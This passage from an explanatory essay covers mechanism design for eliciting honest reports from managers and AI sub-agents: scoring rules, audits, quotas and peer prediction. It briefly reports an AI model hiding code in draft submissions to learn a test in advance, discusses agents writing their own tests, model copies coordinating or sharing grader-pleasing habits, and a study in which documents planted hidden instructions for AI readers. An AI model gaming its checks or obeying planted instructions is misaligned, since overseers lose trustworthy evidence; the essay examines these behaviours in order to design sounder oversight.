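| audited pivot mechanism | yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

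Adding a proper score cut the average rise in stated confidence over the neutral repeat from 0.218 to 0.070. Being selected was worth as much as a perfect score in these experiments, so agents that stayed below the cutoff gave up a gain, almost regardless of how far below it they were. More agents crossed it when they had the calculator, which showed how much they would gain by lying.

Deducting the benefit of selection almost eliminated the distortion, but the researchers tested this only with the calculator. Even the neutral repeats differed from the initial confidence by 0.185 on average. Much of the later precision may come from a table in which the honest report had the highest payoff. Nobody has shown that an unaided agent would respond as well. The calculator also helps only if the agent treats the stated payoff as its goal.

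The simpler scheme, which used only the deduction and score, did slightly better on some measures. The agents' reports led to the same selection as their initial confidence on 92.5% of queries, compared with 85.5% under the audited pivot mechanism, and the agents found the highest-paying report more often (93.7% against 86.7%). The pivot mechanism had a slightly lower squared error, and fewer agents crossed the cutoff under it, though both rates were very low.

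The pivot charge helps more when agents miscalculate. The researchers tested this by replacing the language models' final choice with software that picked the highest-paying report. With exact payoffs, both schemes worked perfectly. When the researchers added random errors to the payoffs, the errors changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under the simpler scheme and 11.2% under the pivot mechanism. The simpler scheme could roughly match this if the planner made the score about eight times as large, but the score would then contribute 64 times as much to the variance of payments.

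With the same kind of software, dishonest reports can lead to worse choices of diagnosis. In 50 database failures, six specialist agents competed to have two diagnoses passed on. The pair passed on was successful 62.7% of the time with a proper score alone, compared with 90.7% under the pivot mechanism. These figures are for agents that calculate perfectly, so they don't predict how often language models' reports would lead to an unsuccessful pair.

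Better-calibrated agents still need an incentive to report honestly. When the web-search agents first refined their confidence together, the squared error of their confidence fell from 0.414 to 0.198. Search quality, measured from 0 to 1, also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364, because the selection depends on how the agents rank against one another as well as on how accurate each one is. Under a proper score alone, payoff-maximising software then moved the reports an average of 0.221 away from the improved beliefs, and search quality fell further, to 0.301.

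### Misjudged benefits and rare audits

Both schemes are fragile if the planner misjudges what selection is worth. With an error of 5%, the pivot mechanism reproduced the honest selection in 46.5% of cases and the simpler scheme in about 15%, down from 100% for both. Such a small error matters because it leaves a benefit of 0.05 from being selected. By the cutoff argument, that makes crossing the cutoff worthwhile for an agent up to 22 points away under the simpler scheme. The pivot charge reduces this distance to about 7 points for an agent competing for second place.

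A planner can know exactly how many credits it gives for selection, but it can't easily know what an outside contractor gains from a reputation for being selected. Zhou and colleagues leave the problem of outside benefits unsolved, along with collusion, budget balance and agents that change the contribution itself to win.

Audits also have to be fairly frequent. At an audit rate of 10%, payments varied 15 times as much as under full auditing in the web-search task and 30 times as much in the database task. In just over half of the rounds, the planner audited nobody. The average payment stays the same, but a cautious contractor may not accept the gamble, and an agent that learns from its rewards will learn slowly when they are so noisy. The firm can reduce the risk by settling accounts after many rounds. If rounds are independent, a contractor's average payment over 100 rounds has a hundredth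 of the variance of a single payment.

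## Audits, quotas and caps where no payment is possible

Scores, deductions and pivot charges all require some form of payment, which many planners can't use. An AI system that recommends a budget rarely controls anyone's salary. Charging a firm's divisions makes little sense, because headquarters gives them money for particular work and doesn't want them to spend it on winning the next project. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) gives this reason for doing without payments, and adds that a grant's value to a division may have little to do with its value to the firm. A planner who can't use payments can still choose who gets what, which claims to check and how many claims of each kind to accept.

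### What a vote can settle

A planner that has only people's stated preferences to go on runs into a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Take any fixed rule that picks one of three or more outcomes from people's rankings, where people may rank the outcomes in any order. Either one person always decides the result, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Voters do this when they abandon a favourite who can't win. (Deferred acceptance, the rule for matching divisions with engineering teams, escapes the theorem because each division cares only about its own team.)

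Preferences are *single-peaked* when the options lie along a line and each person has one favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows that, with such preferences, choosing the median of the reported favourites leaves nobody with a reason to lie.

Suppose five regional managers have to agree on how many days of spare stock every warehouse should hold, and they prefer 10, 14, 20, 25 and 40. The planner chooses the median, 20. The manager who wants 25 can't raise the result by claiming 60, because the median would still be 20, and claiming less than 20 would lower it. If the planner used the mean, which is 21.8, the same manager could claim 41 and get exactly 25.

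The planner can also add fixed votes of its own, which *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) calls phantom voters. Two fixed votes for 10 days would lower the median to 14, and each claimant would still do best by reporting honestly because the fixed votes don't depend on anyone's claim.

None of this helps if spare stock costs the regions nothing and every manager wants the maximum of 60 days. All five honestly report 60, so the median is 60. The planner needed to know what their regions will sell, but it has learned only what the managers want. Dividing a budget is worse, because each division wants all of it and there is no middle position to find.

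### Checking the highest claim

When everyone wants more, the planner needs evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues worked out how a planner with one item to give can get that evidence with the least effort, if it can check claims before giving the item away.

Suppose three divisions each want the same grant, regardless of how much their project would earn. The planner expects Division A's project to earn between €0.8 million and €1.6 million, and B's and C's to earn between nothing and €2 million each. Every figure within a range is equally likely. Checking a division's claim costs €0.1 million in accountants' time and reveals the true figure.

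The best rule makes A the *favoured* division. If B's or C's report, minus the cost of a check, is above €1.1 million, the planner checks whichever of the three divisions has the highest report after the same subtraction, and awards it the grant if its report is true. Otherwise A receives the grant without a check.

| True profit of A, B and C (€ million) | What the planner does | What the firm gains (€ million) |
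|---|---|---|
| 1.1, 1.15, 0.9 | gives A the grant without a check | 1.1 |
| 1.1, 1.3, 0.9 | checks B and gives B the grant | 1.2 |
| 1.5, 1.3, 0.9 | checks A and gives A the grant | 1.4 |

In the first row, the firm chooses a project worth €0.05 million less than the best one, but the check needed to discover this would have cost €0.1 million.

No division can gain by lying. B can win only by making the highest claim above the threshold, and the planner always checks that claim. If B and C both claim less than the threshold, A gets the grant whatever it claims. If either claims more, A can win only by making the highest claim, which the planner also checks. A division that understates its project can only hurt its own chance of getting the grant.

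The threshold comes from comparing two options. If $t_A$ is A's true profit and $c$ the cost of checking A, the planner finds the $t^*$ that solves

$$E[t_A]=E[\max(t_A,t^*)]-c$$

and sets the threshold at $t^*-c$. Here $t^*$ is €1.2 million. Giving A the grant unchecked earns an average of €1.2 million. If the best rival is worth exactly €1.1 million after a check, opening the contest earns €1.1 million in the half of cases where A is below €1.2 million, and an average of €1.3 million in the other half. That also averages €1.2 million, so a better rival tips the balance. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no other kind of rule does better on average, and Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, later found a simpler proof.

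The planner should favour the division with the highest $t^*-c$. That division tends to have good and predictable prospects, or to be expensive to check. If two divisions have equal prospects, the planner should favour the one whose books are harder to audit, which gives every division a reason to make its books hard to audit. A firm could weaken that incentive by requiring the same records from every division.

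Another weakness is that a division with a poor project loses nothing by lying, because it wouldn't have won anyway, and the firm still has to check its false claim. Even a small penalty for failing a check fixes this and reduces spending on checks. If the penalty hurts a division a quarter as much as the grant would help it, the planner needs to check only 80% of the claims it would have checked without the penalty. A liar then escapes 20% of the time and is penalized 80% of the time, so its expected gain, as a share of the grant's value, is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25, which is zero.

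If the scheme works, every check confirms an honest claim. A planner that learns from its own records could easily conclude that checking is a waste of money and stop, and the false claims would then return.

The planner should also keep each division's report hidden from the others, at least if it can make only a limited number of checks. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) finds that under the best rule for that case, honesty is the best strategy on average over what the others might report, but not for every set of reports. A division that saw its rivals' figures before reporting its own might therefore gain by lying.

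### When the truth comes out too late

The planner often learns what a project is worth only after the division has spent part of the grant. The planner can then cancel the rest but cannot recover what the division has already spent. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) analyses this case.

Suppose the planner can take back 40% of the benefit of a grant. If it funds the highest claim, a division with a weak project has almost no chance by being honest, so it would rather claim the maximum and keep 60% of the benefit if it wins. Stronger divisions then have to exaggerate too, and the planner ends up choosing at random. To prevent this, the planner has to give an honest division with the weakest project at least 60% of the chance of funding that the strongest one gets.

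With many applicants, the best rule is a shortlist. The planner includes every division that claims to be above a certain bar and a random 60% of the rest, then draws the winner by lot. A weak division that lies is certain to make the list but keeps only 60% of the prize if it wins, so it gains nothing by lying. If half the projects would earn €1.5 million and half €0.5 million, a good project wins about 62% of the time, compared with 50% in a plain lottery. The improvement is small, even though everyone tells the truth, because the planner checks claims after the decision instead of before it.

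With few applicants, the planner should fund the highest claim, but treat all claims above a cap as tied and all claims below a floor as tied. The cap limits what an applicant can gain by exaggerating. Yunan Li's *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments, Third Version* adds a cost for each check and arrives at a similar rule with two thresholds.

A planner that allocates something every day, such as a slot of computing time, can punish a liar by refusing all later requests. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) studies this threat when the planner has no other penalty. A slot is worth at most 1 to an agent. If an audit catches a false claim with probability $p$, and an agent who is caught loses future slots worth $V$, the agent gains nothing by lying as long as $pV\ge1$.

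An agent that expects to gain 0.2 a day from honest requests has 200 to lose with 1,000 days to go, so an audit rate of 0.5% is enough to deter it from misreporting. With ten days to go it has only 2 to lose, and the rate has to be 50%. In the last few days, even auditing every request won't deter it. If every agent is in this position, the planner needs about 32 audits over 1,000 days and about 44 over 10,000.

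This arithmetic assumes that the planner knows what each agent stands to lose. Dai and colleagues' planner doesn't, so it estimates how often each agent wins and lets the agents object. A winner will object if its estimate is too low, because it will be audited more, and its rivals will object if the estimate is too high, because the winner can then lie more safely. The number of audits is larger than in the example but still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

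Exclusion is a weaker threat against an AI agent whose operator can relaunch it under another name. The planner should exclude the operator.

### Only five high priorities

A division with twenty projects can label all of them high priority, which makes the label uninformative. The label becomes informative if the division may use it only five times. Suppose it raises a project's chance of quick approval from 30% to 80%. If quick approval is worth €10,000 to the division for one project and €2,000 for another, the label adds an expected €5,000 for the first and €1,000 for the second. Using it on the second project instead of the first therefore costs the division an expected €4,000.

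*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) applies this idea to a planner who knows how often each level of priority really occurs. The planner requires everyone's claims to match those frequencies, then decides each case as if the claims were true.

A division has to mislabel some projects to meet the quota, because it won't have exactly five high-priority projects every time. If each project has a 25% chance of being high-priority, the division mislabels about 1.5 of its 20 projects on average, or 8%. With 200 projects and a quota of 50 it mislabels 2.4%, and with 2,000 it mislabels 0.8%. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that being as truthful as the quota allows is an equilibrium, and that as the number of projects grows, everyone's average payoff approaches what it would be if the planner knew the truth. Groups gain almost nothing by colluding,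 unlike under pivot charges. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) “Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions”* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) loosens one bound on the number of lies that the original paper stated too tightly, but the share of lies still approaches zero.

Linking decisions also helps people who disagree. Suppose two division heads want opposite outcomes on two shared decisions. Winning the first is worth 2 to one head and 1 to the other, and these values are reversed for the second. Deciding each by coin toss gives both heads 1.5 on average. If each head instead marks one decision as important and wins that one, both get 2.

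Several things can break a quota:

- **The planner has the frequency wrong.** A division with ten urgent projects has to hide five of them, and a division with one will find four more. Past claims are a bad guide, as Dai and colleagues point out, because people may have manipulated those too.
- **The projects rise and fall together.** In a boom, fifteen of the twenty might deserve priority. The theorem needs the decisions to be independent, and a thousand projects that depend on the same market don't average out.
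- **The division can guess the outcome.** If its best project will win approval anyway, the label does more good on a borderline one.
- **The division's interests differ from the firm's.** The five labels show what the division head cares about most, which may be whatever leads to a promotion.

A firm also has to decide what counts as one project, or divisions will split large ones to qualify for more labels. If requests arrive through the year, divisions may save their labels and use up the leftovers in December, as agencies do with expiring budgets.

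Some organisations give people artificial money instead of labels so that they can show how strongly they feel. Dai and colleagues cite its success in allocating university courses and food-bank donations. But the planner still needs to know the usual pattern of demand to decide how much money to give each person.

### Letting the manager decide

Sometimes the planner does better by letting the manager decide than by asking for a report. In the cheap-talk example, demand was between 0 and 200 units and the manager wanted to make 16 too many. Asking for a report left a typical error of 32 units. If the planner lets the manager set production, the manager has nobody to mislead and makes 16 too many, which halves the error.

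A cap improves on this a little. The best cap in this example is 200 minus the manager's bias. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for three sizes of bias.

| Manager's bias | Planner decides alone | Planner asks for a report | Manager decides freely | Manager decides up to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58 | 32 | 16 | 15 |
| 50 | 58 | 58 | 50 | 41 |
| 100 | 58 | 58 | 100 | 58 |

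At a bias of 50, the manager can't credibly report anything. But if the planner lets the manager choose any quantity up to 150, the choice still reflects what the manager knows about demand when demand is below 100. At a bias of 100, the manager always chooses the cap, so the planner might as well decide alone.

The same happens with a manager who always wants more stock. The planner can then fix the total and let the manager decide only how to divide it among products. If the region has room for 200 units and the manager earns the same on every sale, the manager has good reason to fill the space with what customers will buy. A firm can also combine a cap with checks, so that the manager may order up to 150 units without explanation but needs signed orders for more.

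Sub-agents can work under similar limits. For example, a planner can give an agent two hours of computing time for six tasks and let it judge which tasks need the most. Asking the agent how much time it needs would encourage it to overstate the amount.

### Checking what sub-agents did

Accountants may need weeks to check a division's project, but a planner can often rerun a sub-agent's program for a few cents. The case for favouring anyone disappears as checks become cheap. In the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, a planner with free checks examines whoever is about to win and does as well as if it had known the truth from the start. Given five patches for the same bug, it would test the one with the strongest claim and move on to the next if that one failed. It should test a patch before merging it, while it can still reject it outright. It should also count failed claims against an agent's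 later work, because otherwise an agent with a bad patch loses nothing by praising it.

Checks can still be too expensive to run every time. Suppose the planner sets each agent's daily allowance of tasks by the success rate the agent claims, and can verify the rate only by rerunning a large batch of old work. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, found the best rule for this kind of problem, where agents don't compete for one place. The planner picks a cutoff, say 60%, and credits any agent that claims less with 60%, unchecked. It checks a higher claim $r$ with probability

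$$\frac{r-0.6}{r}$$

and gives nothing to an agent whose claim is false. A claim of 80% therefore faces a check 25% of the time, and a claim of 100% faces one 40% of the time. Lying earns 0.75 × 80 or 0.6 × 100, which both come to 60, and any agent can have 60 without lying. The price is that the planner overrates its weakest agents. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that checking 20% of students would keep the average overstatement below 5% of the grade.

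A single rerun is a much weaker check than a large batch. An agent that really succeeds 80% of the time fails one rerun in five, so punishing every failure would punish honest agents. Meir and colleagues use a proper scoring rule to avoid this. In their simplest scheme, the planner checks a claimed success rate of $r$ with probability $r$. An unchecked agent gets a credit of $r+\tfrac14$, while a checked agent gets 1.25 if it succeeds and loses 0.75 if it fails. An agent with a true rate of 80% expects 0.89 if it is honest and 0.85 if it claims 100%. It also gains nothing by failing on purpose, since a checked agent earns more by succeeding. But the scheme overrates some agents by as much as 0.25, and it works only if the planner can take credit away.

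All these rules assume that the check shows what happened. If a coding agent writes its own tests or pastes the test output into its report, the planner has two reports from the same informant. A reviewing agent's verdict is also a report, and the reviewer may share the first agent's habits from training or gain from approving work quickly. Adding a second reviewer to check the first helps only if the chain of checks ends in evidence that no interested party produced, such as the result of a test that ordinary software runs on files the agent can't change. The agent must also be unable to learn the test in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so by hiding code in its draft submissions.

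Dai and colleagues extend their scheme to some audits that agents can distort. But if an agent fully controls the result, the audit provides no information. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that a planner whose audits are pure noise can only choose the candidate that had the highest expected value beforehand.

Even a sound test checks only part of what matters. It may show that a program runs today but not whether engineers can maintain it next year. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that claims about the part the test can't check must not affect the planner's choice, because every informant would make the claim that most favoured them. The planner can estimate how easy the code will be to maintain from the test results and similar past work, but it should ignore the agent's assurances about it.

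## Comparing informants with one another

Audits and scoring rules both need something to check a report against, and sometimes nothing is available. Suppose the planner asks the northern and southern managers whether each of three research projects is on track. Nobody will learn how a cancelled project would have turned out, and the outcome of a continued one may not be known for years. The planner can still compare the two managers' reports with each other. *Peer prediction* means scoring informants by how informatively their reports agree, without knowing the truth.

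### Why agreement alone isn't enough

The simplest rule pays both managers whenever their reports match. They can then earn the full amount by calling every project "on track" without checking any of them.

Rewarding informants for agreeing also discourages them from reporting what only they know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 schemes, gives the example of two people who earn a reward if they label a picture alike. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to earn it by writing just "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. Likewise, a manager who has spotted an obscure fault in a project has reason not to report it, because the other informants have probably missed it.

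Early peer-prediction schemes were more sophisticated than this but could still pay more for false reports. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which people played a simple version over many rounds. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, while people who received a fixed sum were more truthful. The false reports were easy to learn because there were only two possible reports and plenty of rounds. Honest reporting also took no effort, so there was no useful work for the payments to encourage.

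### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way round this for questions with two possible answers. Their rule uses several questions at once:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{agree on the same project})-P(\text{agree across different projects})$$

The second term compares one manager's report on one project with the other manager's report on a different project. Agreement between these reports is not evidence about either project, because it comes from chance or from habits such as calling everything "on track".

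Suppose the battery project is on track, while the sensor and pump projects are in trouble. With three projects, there are three comparisons on the same project and six across projects. The table lists each manager's reports in the order battery, sensor, pump.

| Northern manager | Southern manager | Agree on same project | Agree across projects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on track, trouble, trouble | on track, trouble, trouble | 3 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 2/3 |
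| on track, on track, on track | on track, trouble, trouble | 1 of 3 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| on track, on track, on track | on track, on track, on track | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| trouble, on track, trouble | on track, trouble, trouble | 1 of 3 | 4 of 6 | −1/3 |

A manager who gives the same answer for every project earns zero whatever the other manager reports, because that answer matches the other's reports as often when the two are compared on different projects as when they are compared on the same project. The northern manager in the last row reports the right number of troubled projects but names the wrong ones, and scores below zero.

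Managers make mistakes, so honest reports won't always match. Suppose two managers each call 55% of projects "on track" and agree on 70% of projects. If we compared their reports on different projects, they would match 50.5% of the time by chance. Their average score is the difference, 0.195. The planner can turn the score into money, future work or, for a model in training, a reward.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. They call a rule *informed-truthful* if no combination of strategies earns more on average than everyone reporting honestly, and any combination in which somebody answers without looking earns strictly less. Other strategies may tie with honesty if everyone has looked. For example, the managers could swap the words "on track" and "trouble" in every report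 and still score 2/3, the same as if they had reported honestly.

With more possible answers, the simple rule can reward vagueness. If the choices are "on track", "slightly late" and "very late", two careful managers will often differ by one step. They can earn more by agreeing to call every late project "slightly late". Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is in 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another. The simple rule's condition for honesty held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their rule, *correlated agreement*, counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. "Slightly late" and "very late" then count as a match, so the managers gain nothing by merging them.

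### Agreeing on something easier

Informants can also agree on something that varies between projects but has nothing to do with the question. Suppose both managers call a project "on track" whenever its status report is longer than ten pages. They always agree, so if half the reports are that long, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than the 0.195 they got by reading carefully.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is unavoidable for rules that use only the informants' reports and assume no prior knowledge of how their observations relate. Such rules can't distinguish a signal that comes from careful observation from one that takes little effort to get. They propose having a trusted evaluator check some items at random. The planner pays informants for agreeing with the evaluator on those items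 and pays a fixed sum for the rest. This needs fewer checks than combining the evaluator with any suitable peer-prediction rule that Gao and colleagues knew of.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale needed. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) also questions the comparison, which assumes that careless informants' easy-to-get signals match perfectly. But it still describes the criticism as potentially very strong, because such signals are common. One later scheme pays careful informants for also predicting what careless ones will say. A manager would then report both that the pump is in trouble and that someone who only looked at the page count would call it "on track".

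### Asking what others will say

In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn rewards for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who thinks the pump is in trouble tends to expect more colleagues to agree than other people do. That person therefore expects the group to underestimate "trouble" more than any other answer, and expects the highest reward for reporting it honestly. The original version needs a large group, but later versions work with two or three people.

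Lehmann criticizes how researchers have used the serum. In most studies, they didn't explain the rule and only told participants that honesty would earn them the most. This often worked. In one study, people claimed they would donate 77% of their earnings when no donation was due, but 47% after hearing that truthful answers paid. People who really had to donate gave 44%. But these results show the effect of the claim about honesty, which may be false because honesty earns the most only if everyone else is honest too.

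Some applications clearly broke the serum's assumptions. A survey of psychologists about research misconduct asked how many offenders would admit to it, which presupposes that some would lie. In a study of energy forecasts, experts who predicted an oil price rise of 11–25% or 51% or more scored well, while those who predicted 26–50% scored negatively. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for schemes of this kind is still too weak to recommend them to businesses. A firm might explain the full rule more easily to AI agents than to people, but it still couldn't promise an agent that honesty is its best strategy when the others might be lying.

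### Competing for a place in the summary

A planner that can't pay informants can still decide whose reports it uses. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply this to search engines that summarise several web pages. The same method would work for a planner that summarises memos from seven departments:

1. It splits the memos at random into two groups.
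2. It summarises each group and breaks the summary into single claims, such as "the pump passed its pressure test".
3. For each memo, a language model records whether the memo supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim from the other group.
4. It scores each memo by agreement on the same claim minus agreement across claims, averaged over the other memos.
5. It drops memos that score below a threshold and writes the final summary from the rest.

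Authors can't choose the claims that the planner judges them on, because those come from other people's memos. Authors who score high earn a place in the summary.

Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are true and $\alpha$ the share that a memo addresses. Its informativeness $\eta$ is how much more often it supports true claims than false ones. The memo's expected score is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha\,\eta\,\Gamma$$

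where $\Gamma$ is the average of $\alpha\eta$ among the other memos. Suppose half the claims are true, and every memo addresses them all and supports 85% of the true ones and 15% of the false ones. Then $\eta$ is 0.7 and each memo scores 0.245. An author who reverses a fifth of these positions scores 0.147, and one who writes without checking anything scores zero.

The paper proves that, with enough claims, careful honesty does at least as well as any other strategy and strictly better than writing without checking. If the threshold is set suitably, careful honesty also does strictly better than any strategy that reverses more than a chosen share of positions. If the chance of inclusion instead rises in proportion to the score, honesty is best even with few claims.

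In the example, the paper's formula requires about 5,600 claims to guarantee that an author who reverses a fifth of the positions gains at most 10% of the value of inclusion. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer may be enough, but no memo contains thousands of claims.

The proofs also assume that claims are independent, that sources make independent mistakes, and that the other sources are informative on average. They treat a source's decision to leave out a claim as fixed rather than strategic. This is a serious limitation in a firm, where a manager can choose not to mention a failed pressure test.

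Jiang and colleagues tested the method on more than 2,000 questions from two collections, Natural Questions and ClashEval. For each question, a model wrote five correct documents, one of them very brief, plus one deceptive document and one with hidden instructions to the AI reader. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite carried out every step of the method.

| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval | Supported claims, Natural Questions | Supported claims, ClashEval |
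|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% | 40.8% | 49.3% |
| Prompt to use only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% | 43.4% | 58.7% |
| Remove claims without majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% | 50.1% | 63.6% |
| Score and drop sources | 72.3% | 77.1% | 76.1% | 86.2% |

The ordinary summaries were usually wrong even though five of the seven documents were correct, probably because this small model followed the hidden instructions. A newer model might follow them less often and gain less from the filter. The correct documents also had an advantage because they were all versions of one reference text. Five versions of a false text would probably have scored well too.

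In a smaller test with 43 questions and real web pages, one of which had hidden instructions added, the method answered 65.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.3% for the best alternatives. It gave the page with hidden instructions a low score, but deceptive pages averaged 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages at 0.049.

Another test added four sources that contradicted every claim. Scoring by majority agreement ranked this bloc highest, and only 9.5% of answers were correct. The peer-prediction score gave the bloc almost zero, and 74.2% of answers were correct. But that score is designed to give no credit for constant answers, such as contradicting everything. A bloc that lies about one project and tells the truth about everything else is much harder to detect.

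### When everyone has the same reason to lie

Suppose the northern and southern managers both want to sell the new pump. They report honestly on the battery and the sensor but call the pump "on track", although both know it is in trouble. Their reports match on all three projects, and both score 2/3, the same as if both had reported honestly. If only the northern manager hides the problem, both score 1/3.

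If four of five managers hide the problem, the honest one scores 0.33 and the other four score 0.58 each. A planner that drops its lowest-scoring source will therefore drop the honest manager.

If all the managers inflated their sales forecasts by the same amount, the forecasts would still earn the full score under peer prediction, because they would rise and fall together just as honest ones would. Peer prediction can't reveal a bias that everyone shares, and neither can a median or trimmed mean.

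Shnayder and colleagues assume that informants care about their reports only because of the payment. They say their method doesn't cover, for example, a restaurant reviewer who wants to send the restaurant more business. Most of the planner's informants, like that reviewer, care about what their reports lead to.

Higher payments may not make managers more honest. Suppose a point of score is worth €6,000 and the pump's launch is worth €1,000 to each manager. If the other manager is honest, a manager who hides the problem loses a third of a point, or €2,000, and gains at most €1,000, so honesty pays better. But if the other manager is hiding it, a manager who reports the problem loses €2,000 in score and may also stop the launch. Doubling the payment per point would double that €2,000 loss.

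Lehmann reports more encouraging results for *peer betting*, in which people bet on how many others will give a certain answer. In a model by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, larger rewards make people more truthful even when they have an outside reason to lie. In an experiment by the same researchers, people did more unpaid work to gather information under peer betting than for a fixed fee, but less than when they bet on the real outcome. In another experiment, admissions of breaking infection-control guidance rose by 10%. But Lehmann finds that no scheme of this kind fully resists collusion.

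### Breaking up a shared bias

The planner could compare managers whose interests conflict, such as the northern manager and a finance manager who wants to cut spending. No false report about the pump suits both of them. If the northern manager hides the pump's problems and the finance manager reports them, both scores fall. The low scores don't show who is lying, but the planner can see from the disagreement which project to check. The two managers could still trade favours. The finance manager could overlook the pump's problems in return for the northern manager calling the healthy battery project a failure. Their reports would then match and again score 2/3. Nobody seems to have tested peer prediction on informants with opposed interests, so it is unclear how often they would make such deals.

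An independent source of information is a stronger remedy. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each question has even a small chance of reaching a trusted informant who is right more often than not, careful honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium. The planner doesn't need to know who the trusted informant is. However, the proof assumes that informants have no stake in the decision, and a small chance of being compared with a trusted informant won't outweigh a large bonus for misreporting. A firm whose managers have a lot at stake would need to have an outside engineer examine some of the projects, and to penalize managers enough when the engineer contradicts them.

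The independent source doesn't have to know the final outcome. Lehmann describes a trial in which 1,284 people forecast events under different pay rules. Those paid more for matching a panel of proven forecasters were about as accurate as those paid more for matching what happened. A firm could use a small panel in the same way, provided its members gain nothing from the decision.

As with a sub-agent's tests, the independent evidence has to stay hidden until the informants have reported. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that pool data to train a model. A source rewarded for the amount of data it provides can submit the same records twice, and one rewarded for accuracy on a known test set can discard the records that don't fit. Sim and colleagues therefore reward each source for how much its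 data improves predictions on a test set that no source has seen. Regions that share customer records to train a demand model would need a similar hidden test set.

The firm can also make the informants' incentives differ. It might compare the northern manager's report on the pump only with reports from regions that won't sell pumps, or remove the launch bonus from a few randomly chosen managers. If managers with the bonus call 60% of projects "on track" and those without it call 40%, the firm can use the difference to estimate how much the bonus distorts reports, even if all the managers with the bonus agree.

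### Copies of one model

The hardest informants to compare are sub-agents that run on the same AI model. Five copies that review the same code share their training, their blind spots and any habit of pleasing a grader. If the model tends to approve code with long comments, all five will do so without coordinating. They then share what Gao and colleagues describe, a signal that takes little effort to observe and on which they match perfectly, and they could outscore a varied group of reviewers who read the code carefully.

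Copies of one model can also coordinate on purpose without communicating. *More than Independent* (2026) describes copies that could share quiz answers on a wiki only if they independently chose the same page title. It attributes their ability to choose the same title to their shared defaults.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the majority often outvoted the correct answer. These models had no reason to mislead anyone, so a shared incentive to misreport could only add to the problem.

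Agreement still carries some information. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) found that mixing Llama, Mistral and Qwen models made their errors more varied and their agreement more informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that combining models helps only as far as their errors differ, and that when all of them give the same wrong answer, no measure of agreement can detect the error.

Repeated answers from a single model need particular caution. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that on hard questions a majority vote can be less accurate than one answer. Its analysis suggests that much of the wrong agreement in the open-weight models it tested came from picking the most common answer rather than from a special shared error. In either case, the planner gets a wrong answer backed by several votes.

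An informant can also create copies to support its own report. Division A could cheaply have twenty agents write separate assessments of its project. Sim and colleagues assume that no source submits under several identities. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, but a model can easily word one opinion twenty different ways. The planner should therefore count reports by who controls the agents and which model they use. It should treat twenty assessments from Division A's agents as one report, and five reviews by copies of one model as closer to one opinion than to five.

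The planner can measure how reliable its reviewers' agreement is by mixing a few pieces of code with known faults into their ordinary work. If all five copies approve a faulty piece, their unanimous approval of similar code is weak evidence that the code is sound. The faulty code has to look like the rest, so that the copies don't recognise the test.

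## Testing whether AI models discount interested reports

When a planner can't pay, charge or audit its informants, it has to correct their reports itself. If the planner is a language model, the firm gives it the reports and whatever the firm knows about who gains from them, then relies on it to draw the right conclusion without a formula. Wu and colleagues tested whether models from 2024 and early 2025 could do this, and several studies have since tested newer ones.

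### Advice, referral bonuses and sponsored videos

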